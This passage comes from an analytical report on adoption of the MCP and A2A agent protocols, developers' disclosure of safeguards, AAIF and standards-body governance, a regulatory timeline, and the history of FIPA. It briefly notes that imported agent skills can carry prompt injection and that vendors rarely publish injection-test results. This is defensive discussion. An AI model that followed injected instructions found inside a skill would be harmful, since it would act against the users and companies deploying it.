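Support from cloud platforms is more substantial. Rijo lists Google Cloud, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry as supporting A2A natively. Customers of these platforms can run an A2A agent without building the connection from scratch, but this doesn't show how many do.

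Rijo also reported in November 2026 that only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A. The count comes from Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, a study mainly about privacy settings. They examined the ten largest technology companies, the ten most valuable AI companies on a Forbes list, and two makers of popular chatbots, xAI and DeepSeek. In October they used a language model to help collect the companies' public documentation, checked the pages themselves, and recorded which protocols each company used.

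| Protocol | Companies using it in their own products | Companies whose models or interfaces work with it, including through partners and third-party packages |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | 16 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| A2A | 5 of 22 | 12 of 22 |

The second column helps explain why A2A has many supporters but few users. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, don't use A2A in their own products, but customers can run the two companies' models inside A2A agents on Amazon's or Microsoft's platforms.

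"AI firms" is a loose description of the 22, which include the chipmakers TSMC and SK Hynix, which offer the public no agent, and Safe Superintelligence and Skild AI, which had no product to examine. Without these four, A2A's share is 5 of 18 and MCP's is 16 of 18. The count of five A2A users is also slightly uncertain, because the paper's tables list six (Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung, Broadcom and Databricks). Samsung's entry rests on a research blog post about managing 6G networks, which is probably why it isn't in the total. Kochar and colleagues also call the evidence on Databricks minimal.

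Despite this uncertainty, MCP still ranks ahead of A2A. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* examined a different but overlapping group and found a similar pattern. Of its 30 agents, 20 supported MCP and 6, all platforms for businesses, supported A2A. Kochar and colleagues add that A2A is the only agent-to-agent protocol used by more than one of the companies they studied, so its lower use relative to MCP doesn't mean that a rival agent-to-agent protocol is ahead.

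APIs.io, a directory of software interfaces, measured the use of A2A by looking for Agent Cards on the web. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* reports cards from 421 providers, advertising 2,667 skills, and grades 258 of the providers (61%) as conforming to version 1.0.0. This is better evidence than a partner list because each provider has at least published a file, but a correct card doesn't prove that a working agent is behind it. The count also misses agents that companies use only internally, such as the specialist agents at the cloud data company Eon.

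### What developers disclose about safeguards

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* is the most detailed of these sources on safeguards. Its researchers used language models to find 95 candidate agents, then applied three sets of criteria. An agent had to work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, change things in its environment and handle loosely worded instructions. It also had to meet at least one measure of significance, such as having at least 10,000 web searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Finally, it had to be available to the public, usable without programming skills and suitable for general tasks. Thirty agents qualified as of 31 December 2025: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms.

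Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, such as whether anyone outside the company had tested it. Each researcher covered particular fields for every agent, which helped keep the coding consistent, and a second person reviewed every entry. The researchers relied on public information and didn't test the agents. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

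The eight fields on safety, evaluation and social impact were the emptiest. The researchers found no information for 135 of the 240 entries in these fields across 30 agents. Four agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had their own system card, a document in which the developer reports how it tested the system. Any tests published for the rest mostly covered the underlying model, without the tools and permissions that let an agent spend money. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only these four disclosed agent safety evaluations, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*.

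**Missing information doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing.** The researchers wrote "None found" when they found nothing public and "None" only when they had confirmed that something didn't exist. Twenty-five agents had no published internal safety results, so the share of developers that test their agents could be anywhere from 17% (the five that disclosed results) to 100%. Companies that sell business platforms may well show results to customers under confidentiality agreements. But a company with good results has an obvious reason to publish them, so not publishing is weak evidence that the testing was poor or never happened.

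The Index also shows that compliance certificates reveal little about testing. Only five of the 30 agents had no documented compliance standard, while 25 had no published internal safety results. If all the agents outside those five had at least one standard, then at least 20 had a standard but no published results. The standards counted include ISO/IEC 42001 and older security standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, but the Index gives no separate figure for ISO/IEC 42001. Even a full count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates would be hard to interpret, because their scopes differ.

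Signing was rarer still. Of the 30 agents, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests to websites, so that a site could confirm where they came from, and only three supported watermarks on the media they generated. Some publishers, such as NVIDIA, sign their models, but a count of signed models would overstate the protection because many users never check the signatures.

Kochar and colleagues provide newer data on some controls. They audited 30 products from 18 companies, though not the same 30 as in the Index. Of the 28 products where the question applied, 19 let someone require approval before the agent acts, and 21 let someone limit which apps, sites, files or networks it can reach. The travel company would want both controls. However, only 40% of all the settings in the audit had a documented default, and if a control is off by default, people who don't know about it aren't protected. Defaults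 can also change. Claude Code now starts interactive sessions in a mode where a classifier approves actions instead of the user, so its safety depends more on the classifier's error rate.

### Comparing connections with safeguards

Because the Index covers both protocols and safeguards, it allows a comparison across the same agents on the same date.

| What the researchers found | Agents out of 30 |
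|---|---|
| Some guardrail, or an option to set one up | 21 |
| Support for MCP | 20 |
| Support for A2A | 6 |
| Internal safety results | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Third-party testing | 3 |

About as many agents had a documented guardrail as supported MCP, although some of those guardrails were optional modules that the customer had to set up. Most developers didn't publish evidence that the guardrails work. Developers had published capability test results for nine of the 30 agents, so some reported how well their agents perform but not how safely.

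The gap between 20 and 5 probably overstates the difference in what companies do. Vendors want customers to know that they support MCP, so the MCP figure is probably nearly complete. But they may keep the results of prompt injection tests private, because the results could embarrass them or help attackers. More than five agents have probably been tested, but nobody outside the companies can tell how many more.

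Protocols also spread faster than safeguards because people notice sooner when they are missing. If the airline's server doesn't support MCP, the travel agent can't connect to it and someone notices on the first day, but with an untested injection filter, bookings go through as usual until an attack succeeds. Customers can create some of the missing pressure to test safeguards by borrowing the Index's distinction between "None found" and "None". The travel company could ask each supplier to state in the contract whether anyone has tested its agent's guardrails, even if the results are confidential. A supplier can easily publish nothing about testing, but it takes a legal risk if it gives a false answer in a contract.

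## Who is writing the next versions, and what is scheduled

A two-year contract that the travel company signs this month will probably outlast at least two versions of MCP, so the company needs to know who can change the protocols it depends on, and when. It may also want a change itself, such as a requirement that MCP servers recognise a repeated payment, so that a dropped connection can't lead to a second charge. Its chances of getting that change depend heavily on which organisation it has to persuade.

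### What membership of the AAIF buys

The Linux Foundation formed the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) on 9 December 2025. The AAIF began with three projects: MCP from Anthropic, the agent program goose from Block, and AGENTS.md from OpenAI, a format for files that tell an agent how to work on a particular project (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). CDO Magazine describes the AAIF as a directed fund, meaning money the Linux Foundation sets aside for one purpose. The AAIF started with fewer than 40 members, according to Axios, and reported 305 in October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

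Dues depend on a member's tier. The amounts below are for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation. Others pay $5,000 to $20,000 more.

| Tier | Dues | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the Governing Board |
| Gold | $200,000 | A vote for a shared seat on the board |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on headcount | A place in working groups; can nominate people to committees |
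| Associate | Free, for approved non-profits, universities and public bodies | No vote and no board seat |

The Agentic AI Foundation caps Platinum membership at eight and lists no vacancies, so a newcomer can't buy the guaranteed board seat that comes with it. A travel company with 1,000 employees that is new to the Linux Foundation would pay $35,000 for Silver membership.

Nalley (2026), who chairs the Governing Board and works for Amazon Web Services, describes the foundation's structure in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*. The board appointed a Technical Committee, with one representative from each Platinum member, to set the requirements for new projects and review proposals to join. The board also set up seven working groups, on subjects such as identity and trust, agentic commerce, and security and privacy. These groups send proposals to the board and the committee. This structure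 doesn't give any member control over the text of MCP or A2A, because each protocol has its own rules for changes.

### Who can block a change to MCP or A2A

The travel company doesn't have to join the AAIF to propose its payment rule. It can submit a proposal to MCP's Core Maintainers, who meet every two weeks to vote. Either Lead Maintainer could then veto the decision, though the project expects them to explain their reasons in public.

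Both Lead Maintainers of MCP work for Anthropic. David Soria Parra works there according to Nalley, and Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in April that Den Delimarsky, also of Anthropic, would join him. Anthropic itself has no veto because the seats, which have no term limit, belong to individuals. But for now, two Anthropic employees can block any change to MCP.

The other maintainers can't easily remove this power. Only Lead Maintainers can propose amendments to the Model Context Protocol project's governance rules. An amendment then needs votes from two-thirds of all Core Maintainers and the approval of the Linux Foundation company that holds the project. There are eight Core Maintainers, including the two leads, so an amendment needs six votes.

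MCP's licence lets anyone, including competitors, publish a modified version, presumably under another name because of the trademark rules. A modified version would be of little use unless the makers of the main AI applications adopted it, and so far they seem content to work within the project. Nalley reports that OpenAI and Anthropic developed the MCP Apps extension together, and that ChatGPT and Claude both support it. As board chair, Nalley has an interest in presenting this as a success, but both companies did ship the extension even though they compete directly.

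The rules that Agent2Agent (A2A) adopted before its move to the AAIF give seats on its Technical Steering Committee to eight companies: Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM. Each company has one vote, and none has a veto. The committee can make decisions at a meeting if at least half its members attend, so three votes could settle a question when only four members are present.

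That line-up was meant to be temporary. The committee is supposed to choose a lasting arrangement, such as elections, to take effect 18 months after the project began. If the 18 months started when Google handed A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, they end this month, although the committee can pick another date. Forkast reports that MCP and A2A remain separate projects inside the AAIF, each with its own steering committee. A company that wants the same payment rule in both protocols has to persuade both committees.

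### How the formal bodies decide

| Body | Who can take part | Who decides | Who can block a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Anyone, as an individual | Working group chairs judge whether there is rough consensus; the steering group then approves | One member of the steering group, until the others override the objection |
| W3C community group | Anyone who accepts its copyright and patent terms | The group itself | Nobody outside the group, but its reports are not W3C standards |
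| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | Experts whom national standards bodies appoint | National bodies, with one vote each | A large enough minority of countries |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Experts whom European national bodies appoint | National bodies, with votes weighted partly by population | The Commission can refuse to cite a finished standard |
| NIST | Anyone can comment | NIST | NIST |

The chairs of an **IETF** working group ask whether it has dealt with the serious objections, instead of holding a formal vote. A large majority is not enough if the group has ignored a sound technical objection. The travel company could raise the general problem of repeated requests here, because that problem affects all web software. An IETF working group has spent several years on the `Idempotency-Key` header, which a client uses to mark a request so that the server carries it out only once.

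The IETF has been slower to take up agent protocols themselves. Rosenberg and Jennings wrote their framework mainly to prepare for possible IETF work, and noted that MCP, A2A and AGNTCY partly overlapped, but their draft has expired. The WIMSE group has adopted an identity draft, which is further along but would not replace MCP or A2A.

The **World Wide Web Consortium (W3C)** has an AI Agent Protocol Community Group, which people from the Agent Network Protocol project helped to start in 2025. A community group is easy to set up and has little formal authority. Its work could become a W3C standard only if W3C first chartered a working group, after a review by its paying members. A supplier that claims to follow "the W3C agent protocol" is at most following a community group's report.

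**ISO/IEC.** Subcommittee 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, produced ISO/IEC 42001. Companies take part only through their national body, such as DIN in Germany. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 participating countries vote, 8 can stop it by voting against it. A new standard typically takes about three years, during which MCP could go through six versions at its present pace. ISO is therefore better suited to setting a rule about how companies manage agents than to naming a field in a payment message.

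The European committees of **CEN-CENELEC** work in a similar way, but for standards that support the AI Act, the last step is the European Commission's decision on whether to cite them.

### What NIST has started

NIST does not put its guidance to a vote and cannot require private companies to adopt it, but its documents often end up in contracts. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, published by NIST on 17 February 2026, describes a programme with three pillars. First, NIST will support industry-led standards for agents and American leadership in international standards bodies. Second, it will encourage community-led, open-source protocols. Third, it will fund or conduct research on agent security and identity.

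The agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which runs the programme, asked for comments on agent security by 9 March. Comments on the separate identity paper were due by 2 April. The centre planned to hold listening sessions from April on what keeps particular sectors from adopting AI, with a focus on agents.

The clearest results so far are the comment summary and the resource hub on agent identity. NIST also joined the AAIF this autumn as an Associate Member, which lets it take part in the community but not vote.

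According to some secondary accounts, NIST was expected to publish an "interoperability profile" for agents in late 2026. Such a profile would select particular versions and options from existing specifications, so that products built to it work together. In its launch announcement, NIST promised research, guidelines and further deliverables, but did not mention a profile. A buyer should disregard a supplier's claim to follow the profile unless the supplier can give the document's number and publication date.

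### Dates to plan around

| Date | Event | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | The six companies in the White House Accord have internal safety teams and outside auditors | Voluntary commitment |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for those companies' internal controls | Government deadline under a voluntary accord |
| Mid-January 2027 | MCP closes the list of changes for its next version | Project timetable |
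| 30 March 2027 | Next MCP version, the first that could drop HTTP+SSE | Project target |
| 28 September 2027 | Following MCP version, the first that could drop Roots, Sampling and Logging | Project target; the removals are only possible |
| 2 December 2027 | EU high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III | Law |
| 2 August 2028 | EU high-risk duties for AI in regulated products | Law |
| No date | Final version of A2A 1.1, a release candidate in November 2026 | Forecast |
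| No date | Citation of the European standards on risk management, cybersecurity and human oversight | Forecast |
| No date | NIST's practice guide on agent identity | Plan |

The law is the firmest entry in the table, but even the law can move, as the Digital Omnibus showed.

The MCP dates matter more to the travel company in the short run. If the company starts writing a payment proposal now, it has almost no chance of getting a sponsor, a test and a vote by mid-January, so September is the realistic target. Until then, the company has to put the rule in its contracts with the airlines.

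For A2A 1.1, the company should plan around a published release rather than an expected date.

### What the Interoperable Context group has promised

On 7 December 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and the productivity software company Notion published an open letter called Interoperable Context (2026). They use "context" to mean the information that makes an agent useful to a particular person or company, such as documents, habits and instructions. They want customers to be able to take this information with them when they change agents.

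The letter gives a few examples. Several agents could share one knowledge base. A company could keep its plugins, skills and instructions in one place and use them with any agent. One agent could work on a document that another had made. The travel company might have a written skill for booking conference trips, with its rules on hotels and early departures. If its agent's supplier raised prices, the company could load the same skill into a competitor's agent.

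The four companies commit to expanding support for standards that make this possible. They will adopt and extend existing standards and jointly develop new ones where none exist. They name MCP, AGENTS.md, Agent Skills and Agent Plugins as foundations. They do not list A2A, although Microsoft sits on A2A's steering committee.

The letter makes wide exceptions for conversation histories, memories, personalisation and other internal states, which users and platforms may expect to stay private within one agent, and for providers' proprietary information about their models. If the travel agent has learned over a year that an employee never takes flights before eight, that knowledge might not move with her. Some of these exceptions have good privacy reasons, but losing accumulated memory is also one of the main inconveniences of leaving a supplier.

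Notion may want to go further than the letter does. *英伟达、微软、OpenAI 宣布结盟以推动AI智能体数据互通* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, says that Notion started the effort and approached Microsoft. It quotes Notion's founder as particularly interested in skills, memories and plugins, and as saying that there is still no effective way to make them interoperable. It also says that agents produced more of the data in Notion last month than people did, which helps explain why the company cares who can read it.

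Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Meta have not signed the letter. Anthropic's absence is awkward because its employees can veto changes to MCP, the first standard the letter names. The four companies that signed can adopt MCP freely, but they can't extend the official version without those employees' agreement. The letter also has no timetable, no voting rules and no way to check whether members keep their commitments. Companies can ask to join the working group by e-mail.

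The letter also doesn't address the security of imported context. A skill consists of instructions the model is supposed to follow, so an untrustworthy source can use one for prompt injection. The travel company should review and hash each skill before loading it, as it would a new tool description.

### Convergence, proliferation or government rules

Several mergers and joint projects support the view that the field will settle on a few protocols. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, which Agentic AI Foundation presents as a sign that the field was moving towards a shared standard. A2A then joined MCP in one foundation. The AAIF's fast growth also fits this view, though a company may pay $10,000 for a working group seat without putting any protocol into a product.

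There is also good evidence that standards are proliferating. EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026) reports that the AAIF added four projects on one day in October, including Open Responses, OpenAI's common format for requests to different model providers. Less than two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft, both leading backers of the AAIF, launched Interoperable Context under a separate name. Buyers already have to distinguish between three protocols called ACP and two guardrail specifications called ACS.

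Most of these projects do different jobs, so counting them overstates the disagreement. Open Responses, for example, connects an application to a model, while MCP connects it to tools. A better measure is the number of serious rivals for each job. MCP has no close rival for tool connections, and A2A has none for messages between agents, though A2A has fewer users than MCP. Guardrail policies have several formats, and none is widely adopted. The evidence therefore suggests that message formats will converge, while formats for rules about what agents may do will keep multiplying.

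Governments could change this through their purchasing. For example, a contract clause requires American defence contractors that handle certain sensitive information to follow NIST's Special Publication 800-171. If NIST published a profile that named an MCP version, a login method and a set of tests, federal agencies could require suppliers to follow it, and private buyers would probably copy the clause. This would do more for guardrails than another foundation project, because someone would have a reason to check compliance.

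But a purchasing rule can back the wrong specification. In 1988 the US government issued GOSIP, a profile of the OSI network protocols, and from 1990 it required federal agencies to ask for OSI in new network purchases. Agencies kept using the internet's TCP/IP protocols, which already worked and had far more software, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995. NIST's emphasis on industry-led standards makes a repeat less likely, because any profile would presumably start from protocols already in use.

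### What happened to the last standard for agents

Companies have tried to standardise communication between agents before. In 1996 they founded the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a non-profit organisation in Switzerland whose members came to include IBM, Hewlett-Packard, Sun Microsystems, Fujitsu and BT. One of its example applications was a personal travel assistant. A message in FIPA's Agent Communication Language (ACL) looked roughly like this:

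```
(request
  :sender (agent-identifier :name travel@company.example)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name fares@airline.example))
  :content "((action (agent-identifier :name fares@airline.example)
              (quote-fare Berlin Lisbon 12)))"
  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology air-travel
  :protocol fipa-request
  :conversation-id trip-204)
```

The first word states what kind of act the message is. FIPA defined 22 acts, including `request`, `refuse`, `propose` and `inform`. It also defined sequences of acts, including one in which the travel agent could send a call for proposals to forty airlines, collect their offers and accept the best. A2A has nothing as specific for bargaining.

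FIPA gave each act a formal meaning based on the agents' beliefs and intentions. Before agent *i* can inform agent *j* of a statement φ, this must hold:

*B*ᵢφ ∧ ¬*B*ᵢ(*Bif*ⱼφ ∨ *Uif*ⱼφ)

Here *B*ᵢφ means that *i* believes φ. *Bif*ⱼφ means that *j* already believes φ or its opposite, and *Uif*ⱼφ means that *j* leans towards one of them. So the sender must believe the statement and must not think the receiver already has a view on it. The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected in 1998 that outsiders could not check such a rule because they can't see what an agent believes. A tester could confirm that the airline's message was well formed, but not that the airline's agent believed the seats existed.

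FIPA did quite well on some of the five questions about maturity. It had fixed texts and a process for changing them, and independent programs such as JADE and FIPA-OS exchanged messages in trials. Universities used its specifications widely, but businesses mostly connected their systems with ordinary web interfaces instead, which were simpler and did not require both sides to agree first on a formal vocabulary for a subject such as air travel. FIPA dissolved in 2005, and its work passed to a committee of the IEEE, an engineering association.

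FIPA had a neutral foundation and a long list of members, so neither proves that a protocol will last. MCP is in a much stronger position because people already use it inside popular products. A2A looks more like FIPA because it has many supporters but relatively few known users, and a plain tool call is a simpler alternative. A2A has one advantage over FIPA, which is that language models can read a request in prose. The travel company and the airline can therefore start working together without a shared vocabulary, although they may still disagree about what "take no payment" covers.

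Repeating the survey by Kochar and colleagues in late 2027 would help show whether A2A is gaining users. If it still finds about five users among 22 companies while MCP's Tasks extension spreads, the travel company's airlines will probably offer group bookings as MCP tools. If the number of A2A users has doubled, a separate A2A connection will be easier to justify.
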